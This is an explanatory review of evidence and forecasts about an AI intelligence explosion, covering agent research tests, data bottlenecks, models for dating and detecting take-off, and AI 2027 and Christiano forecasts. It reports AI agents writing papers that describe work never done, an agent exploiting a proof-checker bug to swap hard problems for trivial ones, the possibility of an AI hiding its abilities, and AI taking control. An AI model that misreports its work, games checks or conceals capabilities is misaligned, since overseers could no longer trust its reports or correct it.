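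Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were reading. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, produced nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody outside the leading companies knows how much of those companies' research is open-ended like this and how much consists of improving a score that a computer can check. The balance between the two matters more for an intelligence explosion than whether agents can get papers into conferences.

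Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, ran a larger test. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to published or forthcoming papers and set out the conditions each had to meet. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15. None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check, often because the paper did not match its own code or described work the agent had never done. The table gives the results for five of the models.

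| Model | Average share of research requirements met | Papers passing the integrity check (of 15) | Papers meeting at least 90% of the success conditions | Papers meeting all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75% | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84% | 11 | 4 | 0 |

Whether AI appears to be getting better at open-ended science depends on which column you read, just as apparent progress in chess depends on the scale. The last column shows no progress, while the others show newer models doing better than older ones from the same company. A paper fails in the last column if it misses a single condition, so that score could stay at zero through a long period of improvement and then rise quickly. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which may have raised its own scores but would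 not explain the improvement in the Claude models.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. All three also worked on the study by Kirgis and colleagues, so their paper is not independent support for that study. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a separate evaluation of seven leading models on 36 long research tasks, similarly concluded that current agents work more like engineering optimisers than fully autonomous researchers.

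There is good evidence of a gap, but less evidence that it is growing. The two rejected papers came from one model at one time, and the newer models in the larger test were catching up with the scientists' requirements. It is also unclear how an extra point on a research rubric compares with solving a famous mathematical problem. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with better models, which would at least show whether the reviewers' scores are rising.

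The 2026 results count against the claim that all the important abilities improve together, but they don't rule out an explosion that starts in the verifiable domains and spreads to others.

### The shortage of training data

AI is easier to train, as well as to test, on tasks whose answers can be verified. An AI system can write a large number of mathematical problems, attempt them all and keep only the answers that pass a check, which then become training data for the next model. Research judgement has no equally quick check, and Ord thinks that AI might stay stuck below human level in areas without such a check, even with unlimited computing power.

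Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) suggest in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that more records of human work might not give AI the abilities it lacks. Some brain functions, such as monitoring one's own thinking or remembering particular events, shape what people do but are hard to infer from their behaviour, so a model that learns from that behaviour gets little training in them. They also found that existing benchmarks concentrate on abilities AI has already mastered, so the missing abilities hardly affect its scores.

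Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, argues in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that the shortage of data affects AI research itself. Choosing good projects, coordinating dozens of teams and running enormous computing clusters all take experience, and much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. He thinks that collecting enough data would take months and that the first attempt to train on it would fail. He thinks delays like these could make a take-off last several years longer.

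People who sell training data report similar limits. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds simulated tasks for training AI models. Some of these tasks teach models to resist hidden instructions planted by attackers, and only people skilled at such attacks can design them well. McIntyre told Transformer that the number of such people to hire is limited, and that rushing produces "slop".

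Someone also has to write the checks. *Veritas* (2026) reports that when 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-bench, they discarded 68% and flagged 61% for tests that might reject correct solutions. The paper presents a system that writes checks automatically. On one benchmark, the system's checks reached an agreement score of 0.79 with the official verdicts, against 0.73 for the best alternative. This could bring many more practical tasks into the feedback loop. But the official verdicts came from running the agents' work on a computer, so the result doesn't show that AI can write a good check for research judgement.

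### Could AI research close the gaps?

Tom Davidson of Forethought argues in Transformer's article that an AI system that was excellent at AI research and mediocre at everything else could work on its own weaknesses. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, with far less data than a self-driving car needs, so much more efficient learning must be possible. If AI researchers found a learning method that worked well in law, computer games and drug discovery, Davidson would expect it to work in other fields too. Each new field might then need only a small amount of human data.

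One advantage of Davidson's route is that AI researchers could check much of their progress by training a model on very little data and testing it on problems it had not seen. This would work well in fields where a computer can mark the answers, but researchers would still need a reliable judge in other fields.

Genewein and colleagues describe another way around the shortage. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero searched through possible moves to find better ones than it would have chosen at first, then trained on the results. A language model can likewise use extra computing power to improve an answer, and its successor can train on the improved version. If millions of people use the model, this might generate a lot of data just beyond its current ability. A company could also run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by moving computers from other work, whereas training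 that many human researchers takes years. A large, fast organisation of AI copies might surpass a human expert even if no single copy did.

The comparison with AlphaZero is limited because the rules of a game always settle who won. Genewein and colleagues call the wider difficulty of judging results the evaluation problem, and warn that self-improvement might stall or degenerate if good feedback cannot keep up. Feedback can fail even in mathematics. In one experiment they describe, AI agents were working on increasingly hard conjectures when one found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents objected and organised a boycott.

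Genewein and colleagues also discuss an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that AI trained on human ideas can recombine them but cannot form fundamentally new ones. They think it very unlikely, for example, that a model trained only on science from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. The mathematical results of 2026 do not settle whether this barrier exists, because AI found new solutions to problems that people had already stated in human concepts. Genewein and colleagues treat all these obstacles as open questions and do not rule out that progress will keep accelerating.

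Better experiments could help to decide between Davidson and Reed. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tests whether agents that improve on one set of tasks also do better, with the same computing budget, on tasks not used to select them. It compares them with a strong agent that human researchers developed. Researchers could extend this method by taking agents that had improved only on verifiable tasks and giving them the open-ended questions that Kirgis and colleagues used. If reviewers began to accept the agents' papers even though the agents had no extra training on expert research, Davidson's view would become much more plausible. If several generations of models made large gains in mathematics and coding while reviewers kept rejecting their papers for the same reasons, that would support Reed.

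AI companies could also track how much expert data a model needs to become competent in a new field. If Davidson is right, this amount should fall steeply as learning methods improve. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, also quoted in Transformer, expects every field to keep requiring enormous amounts. The companies' total spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, but this doesn't show who is right, because spending would rise whether each field needed more data or companies were training models in more fields.

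## How precisely an explosion could be dated or detected

Even if the standard growth equation were correct and everyone agreed on how to measure capability, the date of an explosion would be uncertain because real advances come at irregular intervals. The equation treats research as a smooth flow, so with the central estimates from GovAI's paper, it gives an exact date, with growth becoming infinite after 16.65 months. Li and colleagues calculated how much uncertainty the irregularity alone would add to that date.

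### When improvements arrive at random

In their model, improvements arrive one at a time, and each multiplies capability by 1 + *h*. The wait for the next improvement is random, like the wait for the next click of a Geiger counter. The arrival rate is proportional to A^ε, where ε is λ − β from the growth equation, so the waits get shorter on average as capability rises. The time until capability becomes infinite is the sum of all the waits:

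ζ = (e₀ + q e₁ + q² e₂ + …) / q₀, where q = (1 + h)^(−ε)

Here q₀ is the arrival rate at the start, and each *e* is an independent random number that averages 1. If ε is positive, *q* is below 1, so the average waits shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. In this model, as in the smooth equation, infinite growth is certain if the returns ratio *r* is above 1 and impossible otherwise, so randomness changes only the date.

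The larger each improvement is, the less precisely the date can be predicted. If each one adds 1%, there is a 90% chance that the date falls between 15.5 and 17.9 months, close to the smooth equation's answer. The 90% range widens to 9.7 to 31.9 months if each improvement doubles capability, and to 6.9 to 57.0 months if each is a tenfold jump. This is because random variation averages out over hundreds of short waits but not over a few long ones. In the tenfold case, the wait for the first jump averages 15 months, more than half of the average total of 25.

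Larger jumps also make a very early date more likely. The chance of reaching infinity within a year is practically zero with 1% improvements, 14% with doublings and 20% with tenfold jumps. Li and colleagues prove that the date is most predictable when all improvements are equal. Mixing large and small ones makes it more uncertain, even when the average date stays the same.

These figures illustrate a model and are not forecasts. Nobody knows the right value of *h*, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in real research corresponds to it directly. Real capability would not become infinite, because any fixed delay in the loop prevents that, but the date of a more realistic milestone is about as uncertain. In the doublings case, capability has doubled nine times after 17.3 months on average, and progress is then about 11 times as fast as at the start. The standard deviation is about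 seven months, almost the same as for the date when capability becomes infinite in the model.

### Why the date does not come into focus

As the explosion gets closer, the forecast's typical error shrinks in absolute terms but not relative to the time remaining. This is because, after each improvement, the rest of the process is a faster copy of the whole, with the same proportions between its waits. In the doublings case, the standard deviation of the remaining time is always about 37% of its average. A forecaster who expects 19 more months could easily be wrong by seven, and one who expects three more months could easily be wrong by one.

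This makes it hard to plan a response that takes a fixed amount of time. With doublings, the remaining time has a 90% chance of being between 2.1 and 7.1 times the current average doubling time. A government that needs 12 months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing has to start while capability still takes at least 5.6 months to double. In this illustration, the doubling time is already 4.5 months on the first day of full automation, so the government would have to start before then. Li and colleagues conclude that a plan based on their model should depend on the current doubling time rather than a calendar date.

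The discussion so far assumes that the forecaster knows ε exactly. If ε is uncertain, and all values just above zero are about equally likely, the average wait is infinite even if an explosion is certain to come. In the smooth equation, with the same starting growth rate, the wait is 16.65 months if ε is 0.39, about 14 years if it is 0.039, and about 139 years if it is 0.0039. Near zero, each tenfold range of ε is a tenth as likely as the range above it, but its waits are ten times as long. Every range therefore adds the same amount to the average, and there are infinitely many ranges.

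The average wait for an explosion can be infinite even when the wait will probably be short. The distribution that Li and colleagues fitted to the published interval for *r* gives a 74% chance that *r* is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of a wait longer than five years and a 7% chance of one longer than ten. When the average is infinite, a forecaster should instead report the median and the chance of a long wait.

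### Telling acceleration from steady growth

Forecasting a date is harder than noticing that an explosion has started, so Li and colleagues also studied detection. They consider an observer who records the waits between improvements and then decides whether improvements keep arriving at a constant average rate, which means steady exponential growth, or each one raises the arrival rate by a known percentage. The observer decides once, after a number of improvements fixed in advance, and must have at most a 5% chance of error whichever hypothesis is true.

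The table gives the smallest number of improvements that is enough. The other columns assume that progress really is accelerating.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time to decision | Pace by then (start = 1) | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 1.7 | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 3.0 | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 11 | 1.7 months |
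| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 89 | 8 days |

Small improvements are easier to detect than one might expect because their effects add up. If each one raises the arrival rate by a fraction ℓ, the tenth wait is shorter by about ten such steps and the hundredth by about a hundred. The evidence therefore grows with the cube of the number of improvements, and the number needed for detection is roughly 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3) when ℓ is small. For 1% improvements, ℓ is about 0.0039 and the formula gives 129, compared with an exact answer of 130.

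So someone watching smooth progress would still have most of the time ahead. If capability were doubling instead, the observer would become confident only after it had risen 512-fold, and by then most people would have noticed without a statistical test.

### What real observers do not know

This observer has several advantages that nobody has in practice. First, the observer knows the normal rate of progress. Li and colleagues' calculations suggest that an observer who had to estimate it would need about 1.6 times as many improvements, although they have not proved this. The observer also knows how strong the acceleration would be. If it might be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations is enough to detect it reliably. The observer knows, too, that any acceleration began with the first recorded improvement, whereas a real one might start at any time. Finally, the observer decides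 only once, whereas people watching for an explosion would check again after every new result, which produces more false alarms.

The test also assumes that the observer sees every improvement as it happens. Li and colleagues use OpenAI's mathematics results to show how hard it is even to count new ideas. On 6 October 2026 the company released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Someone counting ideas could have reported 722, 719 or 372. Improvements to AI are even harder to count, because a change that helps in a small experiment may prove worthless in a full training run months later.

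Measures of activity have a different weakness. By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents were running for 3.1 workdays per human workday. This figure would rise if the company bought more computers, so it cannot be converted into an estimate of *r*.

Real observers have some advantages over the model's observer, who sees only arrival times. METR, for example, could examine Anthropic's staffing, spending and computing power. Its estimate that progress had become 1.9 times as fast is close to the 1.7 at which the model's observer of 1% improvements decides. But METR was comparing one period with another, so its figure could reflect either a single jump to a new steady pace or the start of a continuing acceleration.

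### What a finite record leaves open

In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population estimates. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade of their paper, and in October 2026 Li and colleagues pointed out that the population was still finite. The curve had fitted the past data reasonably well, but this did not mean that growth would continue to follow it.

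Ord explains why a longer record would not have solved the problem. Whether growth is singular depends on how fast capability rises at every level up to infinity, and any record covers only some of those levels. Two processes could match exactly until capability had risen a millionfold, after which one might level off and the other accelerate. Faster growth later can also make up for slow growth in one range, so a record of slow growth does not rule out a singularity. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor exclude a singularity without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve.

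Measurement error makes this worse near the threshold. Suppose the speed of progress is proportional to A^0.99 in one process and A^1.01 in another, where A is capability, and both start at the same speed. Only the second reaches infinity in finite time, but once capability has risen a thousandfold in each, the second is just 15% faster. METR's 95% interval for Anthropic's speed-up runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which is far too wide to reveal a 15% difference.

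A defender can reply that nobody needs to prove that growth is singular, since a minimum generation time rules it out anyway. If years of progress are taking place within months, that will be visible in the record. But how much longer the acceleration will last can't be determined from the record alone, because it also depends on levels of capability that nobody has observed.

Experts who disagree about AI have run into the same difficulty. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report on a day-and-a-half workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, held in July 2025. Participants came from leading AI companies, government, universities and non-profits. They often talked past one another because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed:

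- *Explosion.* AI takes over more and more of the research, and each gain speeds up the next.
- *Fizzle.* AI takes over more and more of the research, but the results are too meagre to keep the process going.
- *Bottleneck.* AI automates some tasks, and the remaining human tasks limit the overall pace.
- *Expanding pie.* As AI automates the existing tasks, people keep finding new ones that only they can do. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it.

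In all four, AI at first does a growing share of today's research tasks, so a rise in that share does little to distinguish them. Each side can also explain away evidence that seems to favour the other. At the time of the workshop, AI models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the models to the computer and predict rapid improvement once someone fixed it. When AI did automate a task, those who expected slow progress could say that the task had been unusually easy to specify and check. Toner and colleagues therefore warn that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

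### What weak evidence can do

Evidence that doesn't settle the question can still change how likely each answer is. The table shows how evidence typically builds up in the earlier doublings case if progress really is accelerating, for someone who initially thinks there is a 20% chance that it is.

| Doublings seen | Odds of acceleration multiplied by | New probability | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
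| 5 | 2.3 | 36% | 4.9 months |
| 7 | 9.6 | 71% | 2.9 months |
| 9 | 98 | 96% | 1.7 months |

Waiting for near-certainty leaves less than two months, while acting at 36% leaves almost five but produces more false alarms. Those extra false alarms might be acceptable for precautions that take little effort, such as drawing up an emergency plan, but not for stopping all AI research. Participants in the workshop took a similar view. They disagreed widely about how likely an explosion was, but broadly agreed that it was possible and that preparations should begin.

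Several weak indicators can together provide strong evidence, but only if they are at least partly independent. A large purchase of computers could raise benchmark scores, agent activity and the number of experiments at once, so these increases would not be three separate signs of an explosion. Writing down predictions beforehand also makes evidence harder to explain away. If a forecaster predicts that AI will stall at choosing research projects and it then chooses them well, the forecaster can less credibly claim that the task was always easy.

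### Which indicators would help

Toner and colleagues marked three indicators as especially valuable and especially feasible to collect: the length of task that AI can complete, the pace of AI research itself, and the impressions of researchers at AI companies. Two of these have become less informative since the workshop. METR's test can't estimate time horizons beyond 16 hours, and Anthropic's staff estimated speed-ups far larger than the measured change in the company's progress.

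The pace of research has proved a better indicator. One measure of it is compute efficiency. If this year's methods need half as much computing power as last year's to reach the same score, Chan and colleagues count this as a twofold improvement. The measure is close to what *A* stands for in the growth equation, and it removes the direct effect of buying more computers. The data would still not be easy to collect, because companies might have to train additional models.

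Generation times would be a useful addition. Ord particularly wants to know how long companies take to complete the main stage of training and the reinforcement learning that follows it. These times are measured in days or months, so they don't require an agreed scale of intelligence. If they kept falling, the loop would still have room to speed up, but if they levelled off while capability continued to rise, the most explosive phase might be ending.

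Other indicators could help distinguish the workshop's four pictures. If researchers keep moving to new kinds of work that AI can't do, that supports the expanding pie picture. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking such shifts with time-tracking software, although this raises privacy concerns. How a company divides its computing power may reveal more than what its staff say about AI. If managers give most of it to experiments that AI designed, even when it is scarce, they presumably trust the AI's research judgement.

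Toner and colleagues expect changes in hiring to come late, because a company may sideline its researchers well before it stops employing them. Benchmarks can give earlier warning. The workshop ranked research tasks in four levels, starting with engineering and followed by running experiments, proposing ideas, and setting a research strategy. The time AI takes to move up each level may indicate when it will reach the highest. When their report appeared in January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. The tests of open-ended research by Kirgis, Lee and their colleagues have since begun to fill that gap.

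Most of the other figures exist only inside companies. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report on GovAI's paper, the researchers want auditors inside the leading companies. They also want companies to report how much of their research is automated, how fast it is progressing, how they divide their research spending and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. Toner and colleagues warn that strict reporting laws could lead companies that now share information informally to let their lawyers decide what to release. They suggest companies could give governments detailed figures in confidence and publish a more general version.

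Companies could also disclose the gap between their best internal model and their best released one. In the doublings case, even a perfect statistical test leaves less than two months. If a company withheld its new models for three months, outsiders who could study only the released ones would typically reach the same conclusion after those two months had passed.

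## What take-off forecasts assume and how they have fared

Heinz von Foerster's 1960 curve, which reached infinite world population on 13 November 2026, came with an error margin of five and a half years either way. The margin covered mistakes in fitting the curve to past data, but not the possibility that population would stop following it. The curve put population in year *t* at 179 billion divided by (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99. Later United Nations estimates show how it did:

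| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The forecast slightly underestimated population until the early 1990s, even though population growth had been slowing since the late 1960s. It did well for thirty years but was wrong about the event it was made to predict.

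Take-off forecasts have a much shorter record. Each also depends on assumptions about the start, speed and end point of take-off, and these often affect the predicted date more than the data do.

### Fast or discontinuous?

In 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how quickly AI would transform the world. Hanson expected a gradual change over decades, like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected it to take between a few hours and a few years. The AI researcher Paul Christiano later argued for gradual change. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes his 2018 test, which counts take-off as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

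World output now grows roughly 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. A four-year doubling requires growth of 19% a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100%. Even Christiano's "slow" take-off would be faster than any economic growth the world has had.

His main argument was that if people can build something impressive, they could usually have built a slightly worse version a little earlier. AI would therefore be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it, and even mediocre self-improvement would speed up progress. He still gave a fast take-off about a one in three chance.

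Yudkowsky objected to using world output as the measure because the economy could look normal until a catastrophe. Regulators might keep useful AI out of the economy, so AI could destroy the world before ordinary people could buy a self-driving car. An AI system with the goal of harming people might also hide its abilities until it was strong enough to win.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the underlying progress would be smooth. A nuclear bomb either works or doesn't, so there is no slightly worse version to serve as a warning. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to science and spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for scientific ability, so it had left large, easy improvements unused. AI companies are trying to make useful products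 and would take such improvements as soon as they found them. This is a good reason not to rely on the chimpanzee example, but it doesn't rule out a threshold that nobody knows how to approach gradually.

The two men were partly arguing about different things. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes fast progress, which can follow a single steep curve, from discontinuous progress, in which capability or its rate of growth suddenly jumps. Guns improved continuously over centuries, though the pace rose sharply during the Industrial Revolution. Aircraft and nuclear weapons are closer to jumps. The essay concludes that Good's feedback loop is a reason to expect fast progress once AI surpasses people, but not a reason to expect a jump before then.

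Christiano's test mixes the two properties. Suppose world output is growing by about 3% a year and the growth rate itself rises smoothly. If the growth rate rises by half every year, the first four-year doubling ends about a year before the first one-year doubling begins. If the growth rate quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling begins about nine months before the first four-year doubling ends. The second economy therefore fails the test for a slow take-off, even though its growth rises smoothly throughout.

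Continuous progress can also bring superintelligence sooner. As the essay points out, if AI gradually speeds up research before reaching the human level, it reaches that level earlier than it would if the speed-up began only at that point. Rejecting a sudden jump is therefore not, by itself, a reason to expect a later date.

So far, events have supported Christiano on continuity more than on pace. AI assisted researchers for years before METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which fits the idea that mediocre AI comes before great AI. But world output is growing far more slowly than 19% a year. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and doubled output within a year, take-off would count as fast by Christiano's test. Christiano said in an interview that the most obvious mistake in his past predictions was expecting AI to progress much more slowly than it has (discussed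 in Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

### Where AI 2027 got its start date

The best-known recent forecast is AI 2027, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at a leading company in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by December. The group also published separate forecasts of when take-off might start and how fast it might go.

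The scenario's take-off begins with a "superhuman coder". By the standard in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. Eli Lifland's overall median for this milestone was 2030 and Nikola Jurkovic's was 2028. Three professional forecasters who contributed to the project had a combined median of 2033. The scenario's date of 2027 was earlier than all of these medians, although their models made 2027 one of the most likely single years.

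One of their two models extended the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. The best public system then had a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, and their central estimate was a doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. The table shows how long the trend would take to reach each horizon, without the forecasters' adjustments for cost, speed and AI's help with research.

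| Assumed trend | Six-week horizon | Ten-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 29 months | 37 months |

The disagreement about the required horizon moves the date by more than two years if the trend is steady, but by only eight months if doubling times shrink, because the horizon then becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028, whatever the required horizon. Lifland gave shrinking doubling times a probability of 45% and Jurkovic 40%, because an AI system able to do a one-month task may need few new skills to do a two-month task. That is plausible, but it means that nearly half the forecast followed a curve that, like von Foerster's, becomes infinite on a fixed date.

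The model was also sensitive to ordinary revisions and mistakes. In May 2025, Lifland's changes in response to feedback made his median forecasts from both models later by two years. Lifland and Jurkovic later disclosed that a coding error had exaggerated the help AI would give researchers along the way, shifting the second model's median by about nine months.

### How the forecast turns years into months

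To estimate the speed of take-off, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) took March 2027 as given and defined three further milestones in *Takeoff Forecast*. A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human researcher at every part of the job, but is much faster and cheap enough to run in large numbers. A superintelligent AI researcher is better than the best human researcher by twice the margin that separates the best from the typical researcher at a leading company. Artificial superintelligence has a similar advantage over the best professionals in every intellectual field.

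Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help or more computing power. They then estimated how much the AI at each milestone would speed up software research.

| Milestone | Speed-up | Human-only time to the next milestone | With AI's help | Median date (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | 4.8 months | March 2027 (assumed) |
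| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 3.6 months | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 1.9 months | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

The fourth column comes from a simplified version of their calculation. If a gap needs *H* years of human work, and the speed-up rises exponentially from *m*₁ to *m*₂ as the work gets done, the time needed is

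H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

The first gap takes 4 × (0.2 − 0.04) / 1.61, or about 0.4 years. Across all three gaps, 118 years of human research takes about ten months. The full simulation gives a median of about a year, partly because a long delay at any stage pushes the final date back much further than a quick success brings it forward. The simulation also includes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, in which case the first gap takes no time.

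The formula is simple, so the result depends mostly on the inputs, which are largely judgements. Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods to estimate the speed-up of 25. One gave 417, which they set aside because it felt too high. The others gave 26 and 24, and they found the close agreement reassuring. But both methods multiply by the same factor of 2.5 to account for the benefit of making every researcher as good as the best one. That factor came from a survey of eight current or former staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all friends of the forecasters.

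The 19 years come from a simple model of diminishing returns. It assumes that automating a typical researcher takes 10 years of research and matching the best one takes 5 more, so total research grows by half, from 10 years to 15. The next gap is twice as large, so total research has to grow by half two more times, from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 years. If matching the best researcher took 10 years instead of 5, the same calculation would give 60 years. These assumptions imply a returns ratio of about 4, well above the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from the studies behind GovAI's paper.

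Kokotajlo and Lifland answer critics who say that work AI cannot speed up will cap the pace of research. Even if researchers spend half their time running experiments and AI does nothing to shorten that half, AI could still make research more than twice as fast by choosing much better experiments, each of which would teach researchers more. This is a good reply to the claim that there is a strict cap, but it makes the forecast depend on research judgement, the ability in which evidence of AI progress is weakest.

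The intervals in the table are very wide, with a tenth of the probability for superintelligence falling after 2100, so the published forecast was much less certain than the story most people read. The intervals are still too narrow, because the simulation treats the speed-ups as known, and halving all of them would double the calendar times. The simulation also leaves out growth in computing power, which would make progress faster.

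### Behind schedule, then ahead

When the AI Futures Project graded its scenario in February 2026, it estimated that events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Second Thoughts, a blog on AI, pointed out that this figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The speed-up of AI research, which matters most for take-off, was only 17% of the prediction. The forecasters replied that the leading companies' revenue, which had been at 80% of the prediction, had since passed it.

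Some of the shortfall came from a wrong starting point. In comments on the grading, the AI Futures Project said it had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025, because METR had not yet published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. By the end of 2025, AI was helping about as much as the group had thought it was at the start of the year.

The group had already revised its forecast by then. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because the group expected less help from AI before that point. Newspapers covered this as a postponement of doomsday. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns* gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence and quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, as saying that progress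 had been somewhat slower than in the scenario.

The forecast dates soon became earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI system that a company would rather keep than its whole staff of software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecasts slightly more. Five days after METR published its study of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

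| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, scenario | Superhuman coder | March 2027 |
| April 2025, Lifland's median | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| December 2025, new model | Superintelligence | 2034 |
| Early 2026, Kokotajlo's median | Automation of software engineering | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026, Kokotajlo's median | Superhuman AI researcher | Around the end of 2028 |
| November 2026, whole team | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |

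The milestones in the table differ, so a change of date doesn't always mean that a forecaster's view changed. But Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher did move, from about 2030 to 2027.

Less than three months before the update, the team's most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. A well-calibrated forecaster is surprised this badly only about once in 25 predictions. This suggests that the earlier forecast was too confident, though it could have been bad luck. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation but reached no firm conclusion.

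They made the new forecast in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's figures on automation gave late 2027, and extending what staff said about their own productivity gave mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their existing model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up gave February 2027, or a later date if the runs also had to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

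The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these methods rely on data about one company. The earliest date also came from the model under which the new observation was so unlikely. The 1.7 figure is uncertain too. At the low end of METR's range, progress has sped up only 1.3 times. AI's 80% share of that increase would amount to a speed-up of 1.24, hardly more than the 1.2 that the team assumed for May, so there would be much less reason to revise the forecast.

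Evidence from other companies is less dramatic. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their work. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either AI 2027 or METR's trend implied. Naam had little data from Anthropic, so the two findings don't contradict each other. AI could be greatly speeding up research at one company by assisting people, while still being unable to finish long tasks alone at another.

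Mowshowitz thinks many people overreacted to METR's study after failing to react to earlier signs. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### Christiano's new numbers

Christiano now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation but speaks only for himself. In three public lectures in November 2026, he warned of a high risk that AI would take control of the world from people within three years. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he had put the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating at 50%, then raised it to about two-thirds within two months, while cautioning that the data were weak. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down.

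Part of his evidence was a test of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. In a year, AI had gone from doing under 2% of them acceptably to about 40%. He also argued that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same happened in machine learning. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he accepted that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but noted that companies are investing far more in automating it.

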